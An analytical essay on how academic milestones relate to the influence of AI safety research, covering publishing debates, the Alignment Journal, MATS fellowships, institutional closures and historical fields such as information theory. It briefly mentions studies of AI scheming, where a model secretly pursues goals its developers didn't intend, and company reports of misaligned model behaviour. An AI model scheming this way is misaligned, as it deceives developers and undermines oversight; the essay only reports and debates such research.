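In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. He was addressing the community around the forums and effective altruism, not the safety teams at large AI companies. According to Transformer, such researchers had given him these reasons for not publishing: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

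Krueger replied that they were ignoring the people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. Machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety as AI improved, so a readable paper could reach many more of them than before. He concluded that funders should perhaps pay only for legible work, which outsiders can read and judge.

Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled arrives to make their work obsolete. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. One commenter found the idea implausible, since anyone can read a forum post for free, and thought it much more likely that people exaggerate the drawbacks of academic publishing because it is boring and frustrating. The commenter's explanation fits the reasons Krueger had heard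 better than Krueger's own does.

Others confirmed that the forums put some academics off. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who assumed there was a good reason they had never heard of the author. Some couldn't tell whether an article was wrong, because it had too little mathematics or code for them to be sure what it meant. A researcher who had been frustrated by academic writing as a student said that research on LessWrong was often even harder to understand.

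Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, disagreed that nearly everyone was making this mistake. Papers take time, and he thought that aiming for a conference could halve some people's useful research, or cut it further if it changed which problems they chose. He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time improving their models with other specialists, in their own jargon, while other people explain the results to the public. Safety researchers in computer science departments were already explaining alignment to their colleagues. He also pointed out that academics have their own incentives to exaggerate the importance of their results or split them into too many papers.

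Byrnes had written no peer-reviewed papers about his alignment work in two years of doing it full-time, yet he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time on journal articles. When he read a neuroscience paper closely and talked to its author, the author would sometimes say he might be the first person to do so apart from the referees and close collaborators. This is only one person's impression, but it illustrates that peer review doesn't guarantee readers.

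David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, thought Byrnes was making the wrong calculation because most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people. Researchers who consider only their own gain will therefore publish too little. He also doubted that researchers can judge their own progress. They can easily believe they are advancing a field when outside reviewers would quickly find that the work repeats something or leaves an argument unfinished. He said that Byrnes had a PhD and was unusually active in contacting other scientists, and that someone at the start of a career would find it harder to be taken seriously without publications.

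Byrnes and Manheim disagreed more about whom to generalize from than about review itself. Byrnes showed that a determined researcher can reach another field without journals, but Manheim argued that most people don't make that effort. Manheim agreed that peer review adds a heavy burden, and he recommended starting with preprints, which bring many of the benefits without the wait but with less feedback. This is a more modest proposal than making grants depend on conference papers. Funders could adopt it and pay a specialist to look for duplicated work, which would address much of Manheim's concern with less burden on the researcher.

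Two years later, one commenter thought the community had moved significantly towards academic publishing. Safety papers became far more common at the big conferences in those years, but most of the growth came from authors with no detected tie to safety organizations, so it doesn't show that many forum writers took Krueger's advice.

### How insular the field is

Some academics who study language processing share Manheim's worry about repeated work when it comes to mechanistic interpretability. They told Transformer that many newcomers to the subject don't engage with the main academic venues and so tend to rediscover known methods. Two of these academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in a 2024 paper that some of their colleagues had nevertheless become involved, because students new to the subject needed supervisors and funders needed people to fund.

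The complaint is plausible, but it isn't backed by a count of how often this happens. An outside reviewer might ask for a comparison with an older method, which can make a new method look bad. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran such a comparison itself, testing sparse autoencoders against simpler probes, and reported the disappointing result in an online update without waiting for a journal. Researchers who publish informally can therefore make these comparisons, but nobody requires them to.

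The most detailed figures on separation between research groups concern two that both publish at conferences. Roytburg and Miller compared AI safety with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on either subject. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so three safety keywords and one ethics keyword gave 0.75. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 mixed.

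They then linked co-authors, keeping the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. Of these links, 83.1 percent were between authors in the same camp. To test whether this could be chance, they shuffled the authors' labels at random while keeping the links in place, and found much less separation.

The test is weaker than it looks because an author's label depends on the same papers that create the links. When two people write a safety paper together, both of their labels move towards safety. An author with only pure safety papers can't be linked to one with only pure ethics papers, since their joint paper would have to be both. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, so the real network should look more divided than a shuffled one even if people chose their co-authors freely. Roytburg and Miller also classified 51 percent of the linked authors as mixed, which is hard to reconcile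 with two completely separate camps.

Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect the camps needs similar caution. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. They were still on 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration arises because some people have many co-authors, whatever their subject. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1 percent's share to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks.

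The study leaves out preprints, workshop papers outside the proceedings and company reports, so it can't measure the separation Krueger complained about. But it does give reason to doubt that a conference paper will bring a researcher into contact with outsiders. Safety and ethics researchers had access to the same conferences and still seem to have worked mostly within their own group, even if the true figure is below 83 percent. Each group may have read the other's papers, which co-authorship doesn't measure.

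A close-knit group may also agree too readily about what an experiment means. In a 2025 paper, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers had reported that chimpanzees could combine signs much as people combine words, but later analysis suggested that one of the best-known animals was mostly copying its trainers. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues argue that people worried about AI may similarly read too much into a model's behaviour. They add that a small set of overlapping authors, all from one tight-knit community, wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming.

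The comparison is a good reason to want independent checks, but a result isn't wrong just because the researchers share friends. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stricter research because they took the risk of scheming seriously. Companies are now also reporting troubling behaviour in their own models, as OpenAI did in September 2026, though one might expect them to play it down. Transformer suggests a self-interested motive, since warning about risks can make a company look responsible while it continues to build the technology. According to The Tribune, OpenAI cautioned that its six reports describe individual cases, so they don't show how common misalignment is. Other researchers would need to repeat the tests with proper comparisons to settle that.

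### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal is meant to combine the speed of online publication with the checks that critics find missing. Authors must already have posted a preprint, so readers don't have to wait for the journal's decision. The journal publicly lists the papers under review, and any researcher can volunteer to review one, but the editors decide whether a volunteer is qualified.

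Reviewers will get paid, most likely between $500 and $2,000 for each review. Under one suggested scheme, a reviewer's payment in dollars would be

$$q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a$$

where $p$ is the number of pages without appendices, $q$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, $w$ is the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline, and $a$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the public summary and 0 otherwise. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500.

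The reviewers' summary, which the organizers first called a reviewer abstract, appears beside the author's abstract. It explains a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who should read it. This could reduce duplicated research, because readers from other fields would see what a specialist thought was new. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper. Reviewers stay anonymous while they work, but the plan is to publish their names by default once the editors accept a paper, which gives reviewers a reason to be careful.

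The organizers tried paid reviews and reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, for about $850 per paper. They saw very little conflict over the abstracts. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organizers admit that outsiders may see paid review as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and that editors may favour people they know. Both risks are larger in a small field. Some of the best reviewers, such as staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, may not be allowed to accept payment.

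The Alignment Journal's eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT; Benjamin Van Roy, who works at both Stanford and Google DeepMind; and Daniel Murfet, who held the equivalent of a tenured post at the University of Melbourne before he joined Timaeus, an alignment research organization. Paul Christiano is one of seven advisers. According to the journal, a pooled donor fund for AI safety paid for its first year, with additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The journal's existence is therefore weak evidence of demand from universities, as a donor-funded professorship would be. It is somewhat better evidence that established professors are willing to put their names and time into it.

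The editors of *The Alignment Journal* began by inviting selected authors in September 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that anyone could submit. The journal then listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. It is too early to tell whether paying reviewers will produce faster or better reviews. It is also unclear whether to date this milestone from the plans published in April 2026, the opening in October or the first accepted article.

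### Why the journal leaves out most evaluations

The Alignment Journal's editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems can pass this test, as can conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors reject some kinds of work without review, including benchmarks, evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability results that describe findings in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

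These rules would exclude much of the work that has most clearly influenced companies, including the dangerous-capability evaluations behind frontier safety policies. The policies themselves belong to AI governance, which the editors are unlikely to consider for now. A paper that only reported what Anthropic found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 while auditing the model would not qualify either. Even a paper like InstructGPT's might not be accepted, because the editors reject training techniques that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance.

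The editors have reasonable grounds for being so selective. Theoretical work on alignment has few other outlets, since the organizers think machine learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in performance. The journal can only review subjects its editors know well. One organizer also worried that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical field, which makes proofs a safer place to start than work judged by less objective standards.

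Evaluations are also poorly suited to a permanent record. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the result within weeks, and may have replaced the model by the time a reviewer has checked that result. An outsider may be unable to repeat the test without access to the same version. One of the first four submissions is about a theorem on when a group of AI reviewers can safely supervise another AI, which doesn't go out of date in this way.

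The journal mainly covers theory, but its editors also welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems, so work like that of Betley and colleagues might qualify. The board can also widen the scope later. For now, the journal's first article will mostly be a sign of the academic standing of alignment theory. Evaluators had their clearest influence three years before the journal opened, and they may have to wait even longer for a journal whose editors want their results.

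## What universities supply to fields based elsewhere

Companies and nonprofits can do influential research without a journal or a professorship in their field, but many of their researchers learned how to do research at a university. People also expect universities to make a field last longer and leave its researchers freer to publish what they find. The evidence is strongest for training. It is weaker for longevity, since Oxford closed a leading institute in the same year that OpenAI dissolved a leading safety team. Academics' freedom to publish also helps less when they can't study the most capable models.

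### Doctorates and short fellowships

Researchers usually train by doing a doctorate. In the US in 2024, the median computing doctorate took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program and 7 years from the start of graduate school, and the median graduate was nearly 31. These figures come from *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, by NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering.

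Fellows in the mentoring program MATS typically spend about 12 weeks on a project with a mentor, who may work at a company such as Anthropic or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. According to *Applying to MATS*, about three quarters of them continue for another 6 to 12 months. Even the longest version takes no more than a quarter as long as a typical doctorate. But the program needs a lot of senior researchers' time. MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows, according to its *Summer 2026*.

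Demand for places has grown quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. MATS's analysis of the selection process (2026) puts offers at about 120, or one for every 18 applicants. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing power, and free housing and food.

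Most MATS fellows don't have a doctorate. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that about 15 percent of fellows had a PhD, 20 percent had no bachelor's degree, and the median age was 27. In an earlier survey of alumni, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the highest degree was a PhD for 20 percent and a master's for another 40 percent. Degrees understate fellows' research training because MATS also recruits people who are partway through a PhD.

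The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 percent over four cohorts, then apparently fell to 8 percent in summer 2026. Much of that fall may come from missing data, because the education levels listed for the summer 2026 cohort add up to only 75 percent of applicants, while those for earlier cohorts add up to nearly 100 percent.

According to MATS, three quarters of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gives 80 percent for those who finished before 2025 and adds that 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Kidd explained that a similar figure he gave on the podcast included independent researchers living on grants as well as people in ordinary jobs. Some fellows go back to university after the program. Of the 18 people followed up in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* about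 five months after they finished, 61 percent were working full-time in AI safety and 22 percent were pursuing a PhD.

None of these figures includes a comparison with similar applicants who didn't get in, and people who pass such a strict selection would probably have done well anyway. In the earlier survey, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but that figure combines two quite different answers. In a 2025 survey, alumni described how the program had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but credentials and contacts together were mentioned more than twice as often. MATS warns that the 123 people who chose to respond were probably its more engaged and successful alumni.

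Like a degree, a fellowship therefore seems to help persuade employers who don't know the applicant. On the podcast, Kidd described credibility as one of the things MATS tries to provide.

It is less clear how far a few months can replace years of research. Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average, and that staying in academia to get a PhD is a strong option for many people. MATS suggests a master's or PhD with a strong supervisor as one way to prepare an application. MATS's data are less decisive. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well fellows' education, coding-test results and, for later cohorts, reviewers' scores predicted their mentors' ratings. These features explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, and none was a strong predictor in all three. But mentors rated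 only the applicants who got in, so if MATS had already turned away those with too little experience, experience would appear to matter less than it does.

### Who paid for the training

Companies and nonprofits may look fast partly because universities had already trained their staff. Suppose a company hires somebody with a new PhD and uses her research a year later. The lag is one year if measured from her hiring but 6.7 years if measured from the start of her doctorate, and the company paid for only the last of those years. Comparing that one year with the record of an older field that first had to train its own researchers would overstate the company's speed.

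The best available figure on company staff partly supports this. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, according to its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*. If those PhDs took as long as the median American computing doctorate, Anthropic's technical staff arrived with an average of nearly three years of doctoral work. The same calculation for MATS fellows, using Kidd's 15 percent, gives about ten months. Neither figure describes safety staff as a whole, because Anthropic's covers all its technical employees and some MATS alumni go on to other work.

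About half of Anthropic's technical staff also had no earlier experience with machine learning. For many of them, universities probably supplied a general ability to do research or engineering. Kidd, for example, was finishing a PhD in physics when he began running MATS. A count of courses and professorships in AI safety would miss this contribution because it came from long-established departments in other fields.

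Computing departments now routinely send researchers to companies too. NCSES found that among new American computing PhDs with definite jobs, 206 of 391 (53 percent) were going to academic posts other than postdocs in 2004, compared with 378 of 1,372 (28 percent) in 2024. Universities hired more of these graduates in 2024, but the number going to other employers grew much faster, from 185 to 994.

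There are prominent exceptions, such as Chris Olah, who led the "Circuits" work that started much of mechanistic interpretability and has no university degree. People also do not always leave academia straight after their training. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The authors who connected different parts of the network had often worked at more than one kind of institution, and most of those who had moved did so in mid-career. In such cases, a university may also have paid for years of research after the doctorate.

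In that study, elite universities were at the center of the network, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but worked more among themselves. Commenters noted that 200 hand-picked papers is a small sample, and that fellowship programs, whose mentors come from other institutions, might explain some of the universities' prominence. The researchers agreed this was possible, since a MATS fellow might list a graduate program as their affiliation. The map is therefore better evidence of people moving between sectors than of which sector matters most.

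As long as a nonprofit can find enough good researchers to hire, a donor has to wait only for their results, and it doesn't matter who trained them or how long that took. If the field runs out of them, the donor also has to wait for new researchers to be trained, and a lag measured from the hiring date will understate the wait.

Kidd's account suggests that the shortage is mostly of leaders. He said that safety organizations have money and want to hire, but struggle to find people who can soon lead projects and manage others. In a forum comment, he wrote that a lack of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers is holding back growth. A doctorate provides only some of the skills these roles require. He doesn't think safety research requires a PhD, but he believes that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors.

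He thinks the best remaining option for many rejected applicants may be a computer science PhD or a job at an ordinary technology company. He admits this is unsatisfying for people who expect AGI soon. A typical doctorate begun in autumn 2027 would end in 2033, the year he gave on the podcast as a reasonable central estimate for AGI.

### Closures at a company, a nonprofit and a university

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined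 Anthropic, where he now co-leads an alignment team.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits in the field, ended its earlier research program for a different reason. In late 2020 it announced a move away from the main research directions it had begun in 2017, because they had made too little progress. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI survived, so a list of closed organizations would not include it.

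The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024, even though a university should have been the safest place for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it became a leading center for research on long-term risks, including those from AI. By FHI's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The AI governance group that started at FHI outlasted the institute because it had left Oxford in 2021 to become the nonprofit GovAI.

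FHI's closure shows that belonging to a university doesn't guarantee permanence, even for an institute with willing donors. Its staff were on contracts that could run out, so they had far less protection than tenured professors. A funder who wants durability should therefore look at what kind of post a university has created, since a new institute whose researchers are all on fixed-term contracts may be no safer than a nonprofit.

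But these closures can't show which sector's groups survive longest. A survival rate needs a count of all the groups that could have closed and how long each one existed:

$$\text{yearly closure rate} = \frac{\text{closures}}{\text{total years of operation of all groups}}$$

For instance, if two of 40 groups closed over five years, the closure rate would be about 1 percent a year. Nobody appears to have collected these figures for AI safety. The 2025 staff list doesn't help, because all 68 technical organizations on it were still active. Famous cases are also a poor sample, since hardly anyone reports it when a two-person nonprofit closes or a research group ends after its professor retires.

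The closures are hard to compare because they involved different things. OpenAI lost its Superalignment team after less than a year, MIRI dropped a research program, and Oxford closed a whole institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, after 19 years. In each case, some of the people continued their work elsewhere, which an organization's survival doesn't measure.

### Limits on publishing and dependence on donors

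Company researchers need their employer's permission to publish, and at some companies it has become harder to get. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had started to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, which is longer than the fastest conferences take to review a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that the company's published research fell between 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with that report. The company still publishes, and its staff appear on many of the conference papers on safety.

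A company's choice of what to withhold is a bigger problem for independence than the delay. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that its disclosures of misaligned behaviour had been "ad hoc", so outsiders couldn't treat its earlier silence as evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Professors can't reveal what happened inside OpenAI, but they don't need the company's approval to publish a fault they find in a public model.

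Nonprofit researchers don't need a company's approval either, but many depend on a few donors. Open Philanthropy, the donor credited most often in safety papers, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to work with more donors. Until then, most of its money had come from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Kidd named Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker linked to effective altruism, as examples of funders that support independent researchers.

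Depending on so few donors is risky. In February 2022, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and his colleagues launched a fund that quickly became one of the field's largest donors. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

The same people also often have several roles. The Cognitive Revolution's host disclosed that he had given money to MATS and had helped assess it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, and that MATS now sponsors his podcast. According to his forum profile, Kidd runs MATS, helps distribute grants through the funding platform Manifund, and is a board member or adviser at seven other organizations. Both men were open about these connections, and a small field will always have some. But a researcher who wants to criticize an influential program may find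 that the people who run it also advise the researcher's next employer or help decide on their next grant.

None of this shows that a donor has suppressed a finding. Donors probably have more effect on which questions people study, because an organization that needs a new grant every year or two will propose work it expects the donor to like. A tenured professor has more protection, since the university will pay their salary whatever a foundation thinks of their conclusions. But the professor may still need the foundation's money for students and computing power. FHI also depended heavily on donors.

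### What academics can't get

Universities can't afford the largest experiments. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024 to industry. This limit matters less for subjects such as interpretability, because anyone can examine the internals of a model whose weights are public. But a university usually needs a company's help to test whether a new training method makes a frontier model safer.

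Access to companies' models is a separate problem, which money alone won't solve. Most academics who study a proprietary model can only send it messages and read its replies, like the team that missed the hidden flaw in the auditing experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Strauss and colleagues recommended giving outside researchers more access to data on how deployed systems behave, which only the companies hold. With less access, academics may be less able than company researchers to find out whether these systems harm users, even if they are freer to ask.

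A company can withdraw the special access it grants, so a professor who relies on that access loses some of the independence that makes academic research valuable.

The 2022 exchange on *The role of academia in AI safety* was mainly about academics' own incentives. The post called for AI safety to become a respected academic field, with fewer independent researchers. It listed academia's faults, including bureaucracy and poor peer review, but argued that writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. Universities could also provide experienced mentors, and the public relies on them to tell knowledge from quackery.

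A commenter named Simon objected that academia is too slow. He thought that it might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needed a solution in 10. He also argued that pressure to publish leads researchers to study current systems and problems they can solve quickly, and to neglect the central difficulties. The author thought this was exaggerated. He accepted that some people would chase papers instead of progress, but he thought the field would still do better than it was doing then, when it could hardly measure progress.

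Steven Byrnes, who later defended spending less time on academic papers, thought the best place to do alignment research depended on the project and the person's situation. He wanted to direct universities' talent and money towards alignment, but doubted that moving people into universities would help. He strongly expected a given person to be more productive at a nonprofit than as a graduate student. His main example was mechanistic interpretability, where Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress. Another commenter answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating which inputs mattered most to a model's prediction. The commenter expected graduate students to get better mentoring on average than people at nonprofits, though mostly on irrelevant problems.

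A commenter named Lukas also objected that simplifying alignment until it fits into ordinary academic papers may mislead people into thinking it is easy. He thought progress in a field without settled methods often comes from one person or a close-knit group. The author replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that researchers often know where to stop simplifying.

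Simon was right that the pressure to publish favours work on current systems, but this objection is weaker now than in 2022. RLHF and the probes in Gemini both came from research on the systems of their day and changed what companies do. Simon's deeper worry was that such work wouldn't help with very different future systems, and neither example shows that it would.

The post's author eventually agreed with Byrnes that people should choose between academia, industry, nonprofits and independent work case by case. Byrnes's examples of people well placed to work in academia included someone who already has a faculty job. Such a professor can start working on alignment this year, with an existing salary and students, without the field having to create a position, though no academic milestone would record the change.

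## Four older fields that began in companies or nonprofits

One way to test academic milestones is to look at older fields whose outcomes are known. Statistical quality control and information theory both began in the Bell System, the group of companies that ran most of the American telephone network. Bioethics and molecular nanotechnology grew mainly out of nonprofits, although one of the two leading bioethics centers was part of a university. Milestones would have given a fair idea of when bioethics would become influential, but they could have misled an observer about the other three fields, in a different way for each.

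The test uses the dates of each field's founding work, first academic milestone and first clear use. A clear use means that people outside the research group changed what they did because of the work. All three dates involve some judgment, and for quality control their order depends on which academic milestone is chosen.

### Statistical quality control

In the early 1920s Western Electric, which made the Bell System's equipment, controlled quality by inspecting finished products and removing the defective ones. Walter Shewhart, who worked there, proposed another approach in a memorandum of about a page on 16 May 1924. The memorandum included a sketch that NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes as a modern control chart.

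A control chart helps a factory notice that a process has changed, ideally before it turns out many bad parts. Workers measure a few items at regular intervals and plot the average. They look for a cause when an average falls outside the limits

$$m \pm \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m$ is the long-run average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single measurements (a measure of how much they usually vary), and $n$ is the number of items in each sample. Suppose a factory makes pins that average 50 mm in length, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, and workers measure four at a time. The limits are then 49.7 and 50.3 mm. An average of 50.4 mm would be a good reason to check for a worn tool.

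If nothing has changed and the averages follow a bell curve, about one in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance. Using 2 instead of 3 in the formula would catch real changes sooner, but would cause a false alarm about once in 22 samples. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics archive, Shewhart had found from experience with many industrial processes that 3 roughly balanced the cost of false alarms against the cost of missed problems.

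The 1924 memorandum stayed inside the company, as did many of Shewhart's writings, according to the American Society for Quality (ASQ). He published a book about his methods in 1931. He also lectured at University College London in 1932 (*Shewhart's Great Discovery*, Quality Digest, 2024). The American Society for Testing Materials adopted his limits in a manual in 1933, and the British Standards Institution adopted a version of his charts in 1935. Egon Pearson, a statistician at University College, wrote the British standard, so a university helped the method spread in Britain.

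Only a few factories used these methods in the 1930s. During the Second World War, American manufacturers had to convert quickly to military production, and many still had quality problems left over from the Depression. The War Department knew that the methods had worked at Western Electric, so it recommended and later required them. The American Standards Association published war standards for control charts in 1941 and 1942. The War Production Board sponsored classes around the country for thousands of inspectors, foremen and engineers. The American Society for Quality Control, now ASQ, began only in 1946, after the war.

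If the milestone is the professional society, quality control is therefore a case of missed influence, meaning a change in practice that comes before the milestones or without them. The society was founded 13 years after the first outside standard, so using its founding would date the field's influence too late. Using the 1931 book would avoid this error, because it came out two years before that standard, although it came after Western Electric's own first use of control charts, which is hard to date. The society is also a doubtful academic milestone, since most of its members worked in manufacturing.

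The methods spread without much help from universities partly because a factory could try them with only measuring tools, paper and some arithmetic, and could see from its own reject rate whether they helped. The War Department could also insist on them because it was buying the goods. Without the war, wide use might have come much later, and in 1938 someone could fairly have said the field had little influence.

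### Information theory

Claude Shannon developed much of information theory at home on nights and weekends between 1940 and 1945. He published it in 1948, in Bell Labs' own journal, after his supervisor and colleagues urged him to. It addressed the basic problem of how to send messages accurately when noise corrupts some of the signal.

The obvious solution is to repeat everything. Suppose that noise flips one bit in ten, so that a 0 arrives as a 1 or a 1 as a 0. Sending each bit three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, but a message then takes three times as long to send. Sending each bit five times reduces it to 0.9 percent and takes five times as long. Engineers generally believed that making errors ever rarer meant sending ever more slowly. Shannon proved that it didn't. For a channel that flips each bit with probability $p$, messages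 can travel with as few errors as one likes at any rate below

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

message bits per transmitted bit. With $p = 0.1$, $C$ is about 0.53, so slightly more than half of the transmitted bits could carry the message and the rest would protect it.

Shannon proved that good codes exist, but he didn't provide a practical one. The receiver has to work out which message the sender most likely sent. If each block carries 100 bits of message, there are $2^{100}$ possibilities, far too many to check one by one. Coding theory developed to find codes that come close to Shannon's limit and that a real machine can decode.

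#### Quick academic uptake

Academic interest came within a few years. Varshney (2004), in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory*, reports that the Institute of Radio Engineers, an American professional society, set up a group on information theory in May 1951. The institute's national convention in March 1952 had three sessions on the subject, and New York hosted a separate symposium that October. *A History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951) had already covered the subject's history, beginning with the early development of languages and codes. In February 1953, the Institute of Radio Engineers started the group's journal, *Transactions of the I.R.E. Professional Group on Information Theory* (1953).

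Universities were also teaching the subject by then. David Huffman was a student in Robert Fano's class at MIT when he found the best way to give common symbols short codes and rare ones long codes. He published the method in 1952, and image formats such as JPEG still use it.

Mathematicians were slower to accept information theory. The mathematician Joseph Doob wrote in a review of Shannon's paper that it was not always clear that the author's "mathematical intentions are honorable". According to Varshney, most mathematicians ignored the theory until the mid-1950s, when they began to see it as an engineer's sketch that needed proper proofs. The early milestones therefore came mostly from engineers.

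#### Slow practical use

The theory's first use is harder to date. Varshney writes that its results stayed "strictly on paper" in this early period, but he also calls colour television its most conspicuous practical success, without explaining what television engineers took from it. Engineers at the time complained that approaching Shannon's limit would make equipment far too complicated.

The use of error-correcting codes is easier to date. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) is a history by two researchers who took part in it. The Codex Corporation, founded in 1962 to sell coding equipment, built hundreds of decoders during the 1960s, but the business stayed small and Codex left it in 1970. The first code in space flew on Pioneer 9 in 1968, 20 years after Shannon's paper. Codes reached a mass market in the 1980s with the compact disc, whose 1980 standard included them.

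Getting close to Shannon's limit took even longer. Costello and Forney compare the signal power each method needs with the minimum Shannon's theory allows at the same data rate. For one error in 100,000 bits, their figures imply that sending without a code takes about six times the minimum, NASA's standard code from the 1970s about 1.8 times, and the "turbo codes" that French researchers presented in 1993 about 1.2 times. *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015) agrees that the field's first two decades produced some of its most innovative ideas but no truly practical way of reaching the limit.

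Slow hardware caused part of the delay. Costello and Forney estimate that electronics were about a million times faster in 2006 than in 1971, so engineers could build decoders that had once been far too complex.

The other part came from the research itself. For its first few decades, coding theory concentrated on algebraic codes, which are guaranteed to correct up to a certain number of errors in each block. Most textbooks of the period, beginning with Wesley Peterson's in 1961, covered only these codes. Algebraic codes had important uses, including the compact disc, but they weren't the way to reach Shannon's limit, which was the field's main goal. Turbo codes, which eventually did, came from a rival approach that aimed for good average performance.

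Some researchers worried about this at the time. At a 1971 workshop in Florida, now remembered as the "coding is dead" workshop, Ned Weldon, the co-author of a coding textbook, argued that coding theorists had become a small, inbred group cut off from reality. He showed a picture of rats that psychologists had kept penned up together to illustrate the point. Irwin Jacobs, who had helped found a coding company, held up an integrated circuit and replied that it was the future of coding. Both men were partly right, since algebraic coding had passed its best years and better chips made other codes practical. No written record of the workshop seems to survive, and the best-known account dates from about 20 years later.

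Academic standing didn't even keep researchers from forgetting some of the field's best ideas. Robert Gallager described low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral thesis at MIT, which MIT Press published as a book in 1963, but researchers largely forgot his work for more than 30 years. Later versions of these codes came even closer to the limit than turbo codes. Costello and Forney find the neglect understandable in the 1960s and 1970s, when the codes were too complex for the available technology, but harder to explain after that. Researchers from computer science and physics, rather than coding theory, rediscovered the codes in the mid-1990s.

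In 1960, information theory had a journal and was taught at universities, but engineers had barely used its codes. Anyone who therefore dismissed its academic standing as an empty milestone would have badly underestimated its later practical effect. Someone who used the 1953 journal to predict quick practical results would have expected them about 15 years too early. The field did, however, begin to influence other researchers almost at once.

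### Bioethics

Bioethics followed the expected order fairly closely. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969, was independent of any university. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation, and because it was at Georgetown University, its opening was an academic milestone. According to Muehlhauser, Harvard's School of Public Health started a small program in medical ethics in 1972, and the University of Wisconsin started the first full program at a medical school in 1973.

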